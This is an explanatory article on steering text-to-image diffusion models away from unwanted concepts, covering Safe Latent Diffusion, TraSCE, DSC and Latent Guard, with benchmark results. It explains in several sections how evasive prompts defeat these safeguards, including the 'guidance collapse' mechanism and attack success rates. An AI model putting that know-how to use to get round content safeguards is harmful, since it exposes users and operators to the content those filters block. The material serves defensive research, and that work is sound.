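# Steering text-to-image diffusion models away from chosen concepts with blacklists and learned embeddings

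## How a diffusion model follows a prompt, and how steering is scored

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes that noise over a few dozen steps, and the prompt influences each step. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can also draw things an operator may not want to offer, such as nudity, gore, a living artist's style or a company's cartoon character. Researchers call the thing to avoid a concept, and they have built many safeguards that keep a model from drawing it without retraining the model from scratch. Some use a concept blacklist, which lists excluded concepts as words or phrases. Others use a learned embedding, which is a vector optimized to represent the concept, or reference images, which are examples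 of what the model should not draw.

### From noise to picture

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), who ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the group that published the first weights, the encoder divides each side of the image by eight and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 image with three colour values per pixel (786,432 numbers) therefore becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent (16,384 numbers).

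In training, the developers take the latent of a captioned image, mix in random noise ε to a random degree t, and have the network predict the noise from the result, z_t. The loss is the average squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights and c for the caption in numerical form. Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the routine that schedules the steps, starts with a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the sampler subtracts part of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. After some 30 to 50 rounds the decoder produces the picture. Early rounds settle the composition and later ones the detail, so a safeguard that starts late changes less of the image.

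### From prompt to embedding

A separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The early Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder from CLIP unchanged. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has a text encoder and an image encoder, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are close together in a shared space. Several of the safeguards and scores described below depend on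 this property.

The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a start marker and an end marker around them. In Stable Diffusion, it then outputs a sequence of 77 vectors, numbered 0 to 76, with padding after the end marker when the prompt is short (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023). These vectors are the text embedding.

CLIP compares texts with images using only one of these vectors, the one at the end marker. Each position in the encoder draws on the positions before it, so this vector can summarize the whole text. Stable Diffusion's image network uses the full sequence of vectors. Since a word also affects the vectors at every later position, deleting the vector at "sword" may not remove the sword from the embedding.

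The embedding enters the image network through layers of cross-attention. Each position in the latent yields a query vector Q, and each of the 77 text vectors yields a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words, each part of the picture receives a weighted average of the text values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys match its query. Learned matrices produce the keys and values from the text, and those matrices are a favourite target of methods that edit weights.

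### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained this way follows the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, a sampling rule from Ho and Salimans' *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the developers drop the caption at random (10% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the rule exaggerates the difference between them:

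ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(∅) is the prediction with an empty prompt, ε(c) is the prediction with the user's prompt, and s is the guidance scale. CompVis' example code sets s to 7.5. Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w) · ε(c) − w · ε(∅), which is equivalent when s = 1 + w.

For two of the 16,384 numbers in a latent, the network might predict 0.20 and 0.50 without the prompt, and 0.30 and 0.50 with it. At s = 7.5, the first number becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, and the second stays at 0.50 because the prompt made no difference there. At s = 1, the rule would return the prediction with the prompt, 0.30 and 0.50. Raising the scale makes pictures match their prompts more closely but makes them less varied.

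Because the rule is a weighted sum of predictions, a safeguard can add a term to it. Negative guidance adds a term based on the prediction for the excluded concept, which pushes each step away from that concept. The negative prompt, a simpler method that many users know, replaces the empty prompt with a description of unwanted things.

### Where a safeguard can act

Engineers can steer the model by changing the prompt, its embedding, the sampling steps or the weights. A filter can compare the user's words with a blacklist, or a program can rewrite them. A safeguard can shift some of the embedding's 77 vectors before the image network receives them, or alter the guidance sum or the latent during sampling. Engineers can change the weights by fine-tuning the network on examples until it stops drawing the concept, or by calculating a direct edit to the cross-attention matrices. Inference-time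 steering acts on the prompt, embedding or sampling steps and leaves the weights unchanged.

The user's result depends on whether the safeguard blocks, steers or erases. Blocking gives the user no picture. Either a filter refuses the prompt, or a classifier inspects the finished image and withholds it, as the safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion does. Steering produces a picture that should leave out the excluded concept and keep the rest of the request. Erasing changes the model itself, so that the concept should be missing regardless of the code around the model. The literature uses "erasure" loosely. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) count both fine-tuning and steering as concept erasure and distinguish them from filters, which they regard as coarse.

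Blocking prompts by their vocabulary can miss those that produce offensive pictures from innocuous words. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) ran thousands of real user prompts that tend to yield offensive pictures through a text-toxicity scorer, which rated only 1.5% of them toxic. The pictures were offensive mostly because of what the model associates with innocuous words. Checking the output instead avoids this problem, but the check is easy to switch off. The researchers tried the image generator on the website lexica.art with examples they knew the safety checker would withhold, and the site produced the images.

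Steering code has a similar weakness, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it, whereas an edit to the weights is part of the file. But changing weights has its own drawbacks. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) notes that such methods typically need prompts or images for each concept, can damage unrelated concepts, and are hard to reverse after release. A steering list can change from one request to the next. Steering also needs the model to retain the concept it steers away from, which is why Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate material from training data.

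*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the largest side-by-side test among these studies, compared 13 methods on sexual, violent and disturbing content ("not safe for work", or NSFW). Post-hoc interventions, which need no retraining, were generally more effective than methods that fine-tune the model's parameters.

### The test sets and measures

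A removal score alone can mislead. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared methods for removing an artist's style. One method, SAeUron, removed the style from 100% of the images, but it also removed 100% of five unrelated objects that should have stayed. Studies therefore measure both how well a method removes the target concept and how well it preserves everything else.

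The standard test for removal is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them from lexica.art with 26 search phrases covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A safeguard's score is the share of the resulting images that an automatic detector flags.

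Researchers mostly use two detectors for this. Q16, from *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* by Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), is CLIP with learned prompts that sort images into inappropriate and acceptable. Its makers tuned it on photographs that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale, and set it to flag too much rather than too little. notai-tech's *NudeNet* draws a box around each body part it detects and gives it a confidence score and one of 18 labels. The labels distinguish exposed from covered parts and include faces and feet. Researchers choose for each study which labels count and how high the score must be. In the original I2P experiments, only exposed genitalia counted as sexual content.

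These choices change the results considerably. Using both detectors, Schramowski and colleagues found 39% of the images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 inappropriate overall, and 35% in the sexual category. Cai and colleagues reported Q16 flags for the same model and prompt set, and got 35.6% overall and 54.5% in the sexual category. A percentage on I2P is therefore best compared with the unprotected baseline in the same paper.

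Attack success rate is the share of images flagged when prompts are written or optimized to obtain the excluded concept despite the safeguard. A lower rate is better for the safeguard. *SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) reports this rate alongside the inappropriateness rate. The recurring sets of these evasive prompts are Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion.

The measures of what remains mostly use harmless captions, often 30,000 of them from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far one set of images lies from another. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defined it by passing both sets through an image classifier called Inception and comparing the mean m and covariance C of the features:

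FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means the generated images are closer to the comparison set, which is usually real photographs. Some studies compare against the unprotected model's output instead, and FID scores from the two comparisons are not interchangeable.

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defined it as 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the text, so a cosine of 0.30 gives 0.75. Papers on concept removal tend to report values around 30 for an unprotected model, which is consistent with a cosine multiplied by 100. A high score is good on harmless prompts. On a prompt that names the excluded concept, a low score suggests that the concept is gone or that the image is no longer coherent.

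LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two individual images, so a higher value means they are less similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it and calibrated it on human judgments of similarity. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation as feeding both images through a classifier, taking the activations at several layers, weighting them by channel, measuring their difference, averaging over the image and summing across layers. When images are generated with and without a safeguard from the same starting noise, the LPIPS between them shows how much the safeguard changed the result. It should be small on harmless prompts.

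### Why a 2022 model is still the test bench

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, and image generators have improved greatly since, but researchers still usually test steering methods on it, mainly because earlier papers did. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls it the most widely used model in the field's earlier studies, and the 2025 comparison of 13 methods ran entirely on it. A new method tested on another model has few published results to compare with. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also small enough to run, at reduced numerical precision, on a graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory.

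Its training data is another reason. The developers of version 1.4 left adult material in, while those of version 2 filtered out sexual content before training and switched to a different text encoder. *AEGIS* (2026) tested the effect on version 2.1. Two older fine-tuning methods, FMN and ESD, appeared slightly better at removing nudity from 2.1 than from 1.4, probably because the filter had already weakened the concept. More robust methods, including AEGIS, did worse on 2.1 than on 1.4, which the paper attributes to more entangled internal representations. Version 1.4 is a cleaner test of removal because it clearly contains the content to be removed.

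Papers from 2026 increasingly add newer models. *RASteer* (2026) keeps Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its main model and adds versions 1.5 and 2.1 and the larger SDXL. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) adds Z-Image, where it had the lowest rate of unsafe images on four of five prompt sets. The most common addition is FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. FLUX is a flow-matching model, which predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, and it processes text and image in a transformer without separate cross-attention layers. Methods that edit those layers need reworking, so *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) edits certain embedding layers instead. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) does not use the older model and adapts earlier methods to FLUX for comparison.

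A method that works well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can work less well on some other models. The brain-localization study applied its method, CeFlune, separately to five models and measured how often six concepts disappeared. The average was 96.8% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, 93.2% on FLUX, 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2, and 74.6% on SDXL.

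## Safe Latent Diffusion: subtracting a written list of concepts

The simplest way to exclude something in writing is the ordinary negative prompt, which takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε(n) + s · [ε(c) − ε(n)]

Here ε(n) is the prediction for the negative prompt. As before, ε(c) is the prediction for the user's prompt and s is the guidance scale. The method adds no computing time because the network makes two predictions per step either way. The rule expands to s · ε(c) − (s − 1) · ε(n), so at a scale of 7.5 the sampler subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for the negative prompt.

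Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, measured when this subtraction takes effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded which parts of the picture each word influenced. The word "glasses" affected the face within the first four steps when it was in the user's prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt, and the two interact only through the subtraction, so a negative prompt has little to cancel until the user's prompt has begun to produce the object. If the negative prompt took effect too late, the object stayed in the picture. Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked around the fifth step.

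Starting a negative prompt early can add the object it is meant to exclude. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps put glasses into a picture that otherwise had none. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the outline left behind when an object's pattern is subtracted from a plain background. The network starts to complete the outline and, because its successive predictions are very similar, continues after the negative prompt is removed. Restricting the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 removed objects about 85% as often as using it throughout, and GPT-4V, a model that can inspect images, rated 83% of the results closer to the original picture.

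### The list and the extra term

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published at CVPR in 2023, is a more selective version of negative prompting. They objected that a plain negative prompt used as a safeguard changes the whole picture, without fine control over how much, and takes up the negative prompt field, which users want for their own purposes. SLD keeps the prediction for the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, ε(S), for a list of excluded concepts.

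The default list has 20 words and phrases, modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It includes "hate", "nudity", "bodily fluids", "theft" and "cruelty". The text encoder reads the whole list as one prompt, so SLD never checks the items one by one, and an operator changes the blacklist by editing a line of text. The guidance rule becomes

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(S) − ε(∅)]

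The term γ points from the empty prompt's prediction towards the list's prediction, and subtracting it pushes the image the other way. The weight μ decides how strongly. SLD calculates it separately for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε(c) − ε(S)|) where ε(c) − ε(S) < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

The safety scale s_S is a large number, usually in the hundreds or thousands, and λ is a small threshold. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

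Suppose that for one number the network predicts 0.40 with the empty prompt, 0.50 with the user's prompt and 0.52 with the list. Ordinary guidance at s = 7.5 would give 0.40 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 1.15. With SLD's medium setting (s_S = 1,000 and λ = 0.01), the difference ε(c) − ε(S) is −0.02, which is below the threshold. Its size times 1,000 is 20, which the cap reduces to 1, so γ is 1 × (0.52 − 0.40) = 0.12. The result is 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.25. If the prediction with the list were 0.45 instead, the difference would be 0.05, which is above the threshold, so the result would stay at 1.15. Because SLD does this calculation for each number separately, it can correct one region of a picture without changing another.

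Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up period SLD calculates γ but does not apply it, which lets the composition form first. A momentum term carries part of the earlier corrections forward:

γ_t = μ · [ε(S) − ε(∅)] + s_m · ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β · ν_t + (1 − β) · γ_t

Momentum builds up during the warm-up as well, so a large unwanted object that took shape in the early steps meets a stronger correction when the term switches on. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested each on I2P, with ten images per prompt:

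| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum s_m | I2P images flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood spatter but not severe injuries, and it may leave the nudity in an oil painting. On prompts that would yield a nude, the medium setting tends to produce a bikini, and the two stronger settings produce something more like a dress. The researchers offered a range of settings because an adult artist and a four-year-old need different things. For children, they recommended also keeping Stable Diffusion's safety checker on.

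### The original results

The maximum setting cut the share of flagged images by more than three quarters, to 9%. Schramowski and colleagues estimated Q16's false alarm rate at roughly the same level, so most of the images still flagged may be harmless, and the true improvement may be larger.

A plain negative prompt reduced the rate to 18%, slightly better than SLD's medium setting, so only the strong and maximum settings beat it. The test also suits the list unusually well, because 14 of the list's 20 entries are among the 26 search phrases the researchers used to collect I2P. A list would probably do worse on prompts gathered for a different purpose.

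The evidence on image quality is mixed. FID worsened with each increase in strength, rising from 14.43 to 18.76. But when Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of images made with and without SLD, they rated the SLD image equal or better in quality in 62% to 64% of judgments at every setting. The researchers suspected that the stronger settings add cheerful content, such as happy pets, which people like.

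The Safe Latent Diffusion paper also tests SLD on a bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which associates some countries with nudity more than others. Each prompt combined the name or adjective of one of 50 countries with the word "body". On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. SLD's strong setting reduced the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to about 12%. The ranking of countries partly survived, with a correlation of 0.52 between the rates before and after, so SLD weakened the association between country and nudity but did not remove it.

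Filtering the training data reduced flagged images less than steering did in this test. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced flagged images for 29% of the sexual category, compared with 35% for version 1.4. SLD at its maximum setting lowered the rate to 6% for version 1.4 and 5% for version 2.0.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that the same code could censor anything an operator listed, and they urged anyone deploying it to state what it suppresses. At the 2023 conference, Schramowski told CVPR Daily that other labs were already using the prompt set to test models tuned to stop generating certain concepts.

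### Guidance collapse

SLD does badly on evasive prompts, which are a harder test than I2P. On three sets of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts aimed at nudity, Jain and colleagues report success rates of 88% to 93% against SLD's medium setting, about the same as against the unprotected model. The rates against a plain negative prompt were 18% to 35%.

Jain and colleagues explain the failure of the plain negative prompt with what they call guidance collapse. Subtracting ε(n) from both sides of the negative-prompt rule gives the distance between the guided prediction and the prediction for the excluded concept:

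‖ε̂ − ε(n)‖ = s · ‖ε(c) − ε(n)‖

Negative prompting pushes the result away from the negative prediction by s times the gap between the predictions for the user's prompt and the negative prompt, so the push shrinks as the two predictions converge. For example, if s = 7.5 and the predictions for one number in the latent are 1.0 for the user's prompt and 0.8 for the negative prompt, the result is 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.3, which is 1.5 away from the negative prediction. If an evasive prompt also yields 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.8, which is exactly the prediction for the excluded concept. This can happen even when the user's words don't resemble the negative prompt, because the formula uses only the network's predictions.

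Measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 support this account. The gap fell below 1.0 with a probability of 39% for evasive prompts and 10% for harmless ones. A higher guidance scale does not help, because it multiplies a gap close to zero and amplifies the evasive prompt's remaining influence. When Jain and colleagues raised the scale from 7.5 to 20, the average attack success rate over the three Ring-A-Bell sets rose from 27% to 50%, and FID worsened from 18.33 to 25.33.

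### TraSCE: falling back to the empty prompt

Their remedy, TraSCE (Trajectory Steering for Concept Suppression), begins with a change of anchor, the prediction from which the rule starts:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(n)]

With the first set of numbers above, this gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, which is only 0.7 from the negative prediction. Standard negative prompting gave 2.3, so the new anchor does not always push the result farther from the negative prediction. It helps when the predictions coincide, because the result is then 0, the prediction for the empty prompt, and the sampler draws something generic instead of the excluded concept.

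SLD's maximum setting comes close to the same rule. When μ equals 1, the two ε(∅) terms inside SLD's bracket cancel and leave ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(S)], apart from the momentum. But μ shrinks with the gap and is zero when the gap is zero. SLD then applies ordinary guidance towards the user's prompt, which in the example would give 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.0. This weakness affects only gaps below 0.0002 at the maximum setting, which has a safety scale of 5,000, but gaps below 0.005 at the weak setting.

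The second part of TraSCE deals with prompts that leave a small but usable gap. Before each denoising update, it shifts the latent z a little in the direction that lowers

L = −exp(−‖ε(c) − ε(n)‖² / 2σ²)

Lowering L narrows the gap, so this step deliberately causes the collapse, now that the fallback is harmless. The exponential factor restricts the step to prompts close to the excluded concept. At σ = 1, the value used for nudity, the factor is 0.61 for a gap of 1 and 0.01 for a gap of 3, so the shift is very small for prompts far from that concept.

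Success rates of evasive prompts aimed at nudity, with FID on harmless captions, were as follows on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell (three sets) | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85–94% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 16.71 |
| SLD, maximum | 23–42% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 9.2% | 28.75 |
| Negative prompt | 18–35% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 7.8% | 18.33 |
| TraSCE | 1–2% | 4.0% | 16.6% | 0.7% | 17.41 |

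Most of the gain on Ring-A-Bell came from the anchor, which alone lowered the rates to 4–12%. Adding the latent shift to a standard negative prompt gave rates of 11–14%. The Ring-A-Bell figures for SLD and the plain negative prompt come from the paper that introduced those prompts, which may have worded the negative text differently, so the comparison with SLD is less reliable than the one between TraSCE's own variants.

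AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the model against evasive prompts, was more robust than TraSCE on these four benchmarks, blocking every evasive prompt with an FID of 18.77. TraSCE was also weaker on violence, where half of the evasive prompts still succeeded, compared with 95% against a plain negative prompt and 40% against SLD at its maximum setting.

The FID suggests that the method barely degrades harmless pictures, but a test with ten everyday objects shows more damage. Jain and colleagues excluded one object at a time, prompted for all ten, and used an image classifier to identify the objects in the pictures. Recognition fell from 78.2% to 0.06% for the excluded object and to 55.8% for the other nine. A plain negative prompt lowered recognition of the other nine almost as much (to 56.9%), so the loss seems to come from negative guidance in general and not from the new anchor. UCE, a method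 that edits the weights and uses an explicit list of concepts to preserve, kept the other nine at 79.8%.

TraSCE is also slower than a plain negative prompt, taking 14.29 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card compared with 5.45. Most of the increase comes from the latent shift, which needs a gradient at every step. With the new anchor alone, an image took 6.80 seconds, about as long as with SLD. When an evasive prompt is mostly gibberish, TraSCE may return an incoherent picture, which is arguably acceptable for such a request.

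### One condition with four jobs

In October 2026, *Decoupled Safety Control*, a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, Tencent and other institutions, argued more broadly that safeguards like SLD use a single unsafe condition for too many tasks. In SLD that condition is the written list. The list defines what to avoid, and the model's prediction based on it is used to detect unsafe content at the current step, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction stays active. This can work when the unsafe part of a picture is plain and matches the list. When harmful and harmless content overlap, as in a request for an underwear advertisement, the team expects SLD either to leave unsafe content in or to damage the rest of the picture.

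The DSC controller runs on top of SLD and doesn't change the list. At each step it compares two directions: ε(c) − ε(S), which serves as evidence about unsafe content, and ε(c) − ε(∅), which represents what the user asked for. It then either applies a full extra correction, applies one after subtracting the part that overlaps with the user's request, or adds nothing and keeps SLD's own step. DSC considers only corrections that are sufficiently compatible with the request, and picks the one with the strongest support from the unsafe evidence. It begins to fade out the extra correction 72% of the way through sampling.

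On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the team measured these changes:

| Measure | No safeguard | SLD | SLD with DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, success rate | 79.7% | 48.1% | 8.9% |
| UnlearnDiff, success rate | 80.9% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion, success rate | 96.2% | 88.1% | 16.9% |
| CoPro, images flagged | 22.3% | 17.0% | 13.1% |
| FID on harmless captions | 25.04 | 36.47 | 32.68 |
| CLIP score on harmless captions | 31.38 | 29.28 | 28.65 |

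DSC reduces unsafe images much less on CoPro, a set of prompts in seven unsafe categories, than on the evasive prompts for nudity. Human labellers, like the detectors, found fewer unsafe images with DSC. Five doctoral students labelled the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had made them, and judged 15.3% unsafe with DSC, against 44.1% for SLD with a rival add-on called SGF. On CoPro, the human-labelled unsafe rate was 18.3% for SLD alone and 11.9% with DSC.

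These results show that SLD can be improved a lot at sampling time, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis. The team replaced DSC's stages one at a time to see whether each was needed, but only on SAFREE, a safeguard that edits the prompt's embedding. There, every replacement raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion, from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%. For SLD, much of the gain may come simply from adding a second, stronger correction. The evidence that separating the jobs protects harmless content is also mixed, since FID improved but pictures matched their captions slightly less well. TraSCE and DSC have similar rates on MMA-Diffusion, but these figures can't be used to rank them because the two studies used different detector settings and published scores for SLD itself vary widely.

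### Negative guidance in FLUX and other newer models

Written exclusions are still difficult in newer models. Adding "without" and the unwanted thing to the prompt can make the thing appear more often, according to earlier studies cited by Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*. They also describe the opposite problem to guidance collapse. When the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt are far apart, ordinary negative guidance degrades the picture, especially in models that sample in only a few steps. FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, uses four steps, so there is little opportunity to correct a bad one.

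Their alternative works inside the transformer, on the attention features that carry information from the text to the image. With Z⁺ for the features from the user's prompt and Z⁻ for those from the negative prompt, the rule is

Z = Z⁺ − α · [Z⁻ − proj(Z⁻)]

where proj(Z⁻) is the part of Z⁻ that points along Z⁺, and α sets the strength. The method subtracts only what the negative prompt does not share with the user's request. Without the projection, pictures on FLUX-dev, the slower version, dissolved into noise before the unwanted thing had gone.

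The researchers collected 200 cases in which FLUX-dev regularly draws something the prompt does not mention, such as a bathtub for "A bathroom". They asked 111 people to pick the images that lacked the unwanted thing and matched the prompt. Participants accepted 70.8% of the images from the new method and 36.4% of those from the ordinary negative prompt. They accepted 46.2% from NAG, an earlier method that also works on attention features, and 52.0% when the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit was told to remove the object from a finished picture. The new method was less reliable for things closely tied to a place or an event, and in one example studio lights stayed partly visible. Because the cases involve everyday objects, the test provides little evidence about evasive prompts.

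The evidence on FLUX comes from Jain and colleagues, who applied TraSCE to FLUX.1-dev. Attack success rates fell from 82–83% to 3–9% on the three Ring-A-Bell sets and from 49.0% to 2.7% on P4D. On I2P, NudeNet's count of nudity detections fell from 605 to 10, while UCE, the best of the weight-changing methods in the comparison, left 173. FID rose from 20.41 to 21.41, and the time per image rose from about 30 to 48 seconds on an H100. The FLUX comparison did not include a plain negative prompt, so it does not show how much of the improvement depends on the new anchor. DSC's test on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, used SAFREE rather than SLD.

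## Latent Guard: a concept blacklist checked in a learned embedding space

Safe Latent Diffusion and its relatives return a picture for every prompt. Many image services instead refuse some prompts, and the simplest way to do this is with a list of banned words. In early 2023, Midjourney refused prompts that contained "placenta", "fallopian tubes" or "cervix". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures, and reported that some users who typed the words lost access for a while. According to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Midjourney also banned "abortion", "condom" and "speculum", but accepted "stethoscope". The filter blocked one medical phrase in American spelling but allowed the British spelling, which produced images of nudity and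 injuries. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that such bans produce "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

Both kinds of error arise because a word list compares letters and ignores context. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested 161 prompts about people on five commercial models, which censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts. The models censored every prompt containing "nude" or a derivative, even one about visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Yet Midjourney and the models from Stability AI often drew artistic nudity when the prompt named a famous work without using that word, so the researchers suspect keyword matching.

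A good keyword list can outperform learned filters on plainly worded prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, collected 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories and wrote keywords for each category. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the risky content in at least one of two attempts for 79.0% of the prompts. The keyword list cut this to 11.9%, a classifier that works on the prompt's features to 17.0%, and Q16, which checks the finished images, to 51.0%. The researchers had written the list for this dataset after finding that existing lists covered too little, which gave it an advantage. It also did badly on evasive prompts from MMA-Diffusion, while the feature-based classifier recognized most of them.

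*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) checks prompts against a blacklist of concepts by comparing meanings instead of spellings. It trains a small network on top of the image model's text encoder to detect whether a prompt contains any blacklisted concept. If it does, the system refuses the prompt before the image model runs.

### Unsafe prompts and their safe twins

To create the training data, the language model Mixtral 8x7B first wrote a list of harmful concepts. For each concept, it wrote captions of at most 20 words that contain the exact term, then rewrote each caption to remove the harmful content. In the paper's example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". The two captions share a subject and a structure, so a network must attend to the murder rather than the man to tell them apart.

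The resulting dataset, CoPro (Concepts and Prompts), has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Each of its 56,526 unsafe prompts comes in four versions: the original, a version with a synonym for the concept, an evasive version and a safe twin. Liu and colleagues used 578 concepts for training and held back the other 145 to simulate concepts an operator adds later. They trained the network on 32,528 of the original unsafe prompts and their safe twins, but not on any synonym or evasive versions.

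### From a prompt to a decision

The frozen text encoder turns both the prompt and the listed concept into vectors. A cross-attention layer then combines them. It works like those in the image network, except that its queries come from the concept instead of from positions in the picture. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different learned matrices, and a final linear layer merges the results into a vector h_p. A separate linear layer turns the concept alone into a vector h_c. When "murder" supplies the query for "a man gets murdered", the layer should put most weight on "murdered" and little on the other words. The same prompt therefore has a different h_p for each concept on the list.

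Training uses a contrastive loss, which draws matching items together and pushes others apart. With one matching prompt per concept, a loss of this kind has the form

L = −log( exp(h_c · h_u / τ) / [exp(h_c · h_u / τ) + Σ exp(h_c · h_n / τ)] )

where h_u is the vector for the unsafe prompt that contains the concept, each h_n is the vector for a prompt that should not match, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences. For "murder", h_u comes from "a man gets murdered". The prompts to push away are "a man gets kissed", the unsafe prompts for the other concepts in the batch, and their safe twins. A batch of 64 concepts gives each one 127 such prompts. Training took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

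In use, Latent Guard blocks a prompt if, for at least one concept on the list,

1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

where γ is a fixed threshold. Suppose that γ is 0.4, and that the distance to "murder" is 0.1 for "a man gets murdered" and 0.9 for "a man gets kissed". The first prompt is refused whatever the other entries give. The second goes to the image model only if its distance from every other entry is also at least 0.4. To add a concept, an operator runs its words through the encoder and the linear layer once and stores the result, with no retraining.

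The safe twins matter most to this design. When Liu and colleagues trained without them, the AUC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the filter ranks a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer barely lowered the AUC on explicit wording or synonyms, but lowered it on evasive prompts from 0.908 to 0.818.

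### Explicit wording, synonyms and new concepts

The table gives the share of prompts each method classified correctly. Half the prompts in each CoPro test are safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the held-out concepts, the blacklist consisted of the 145 new entries.

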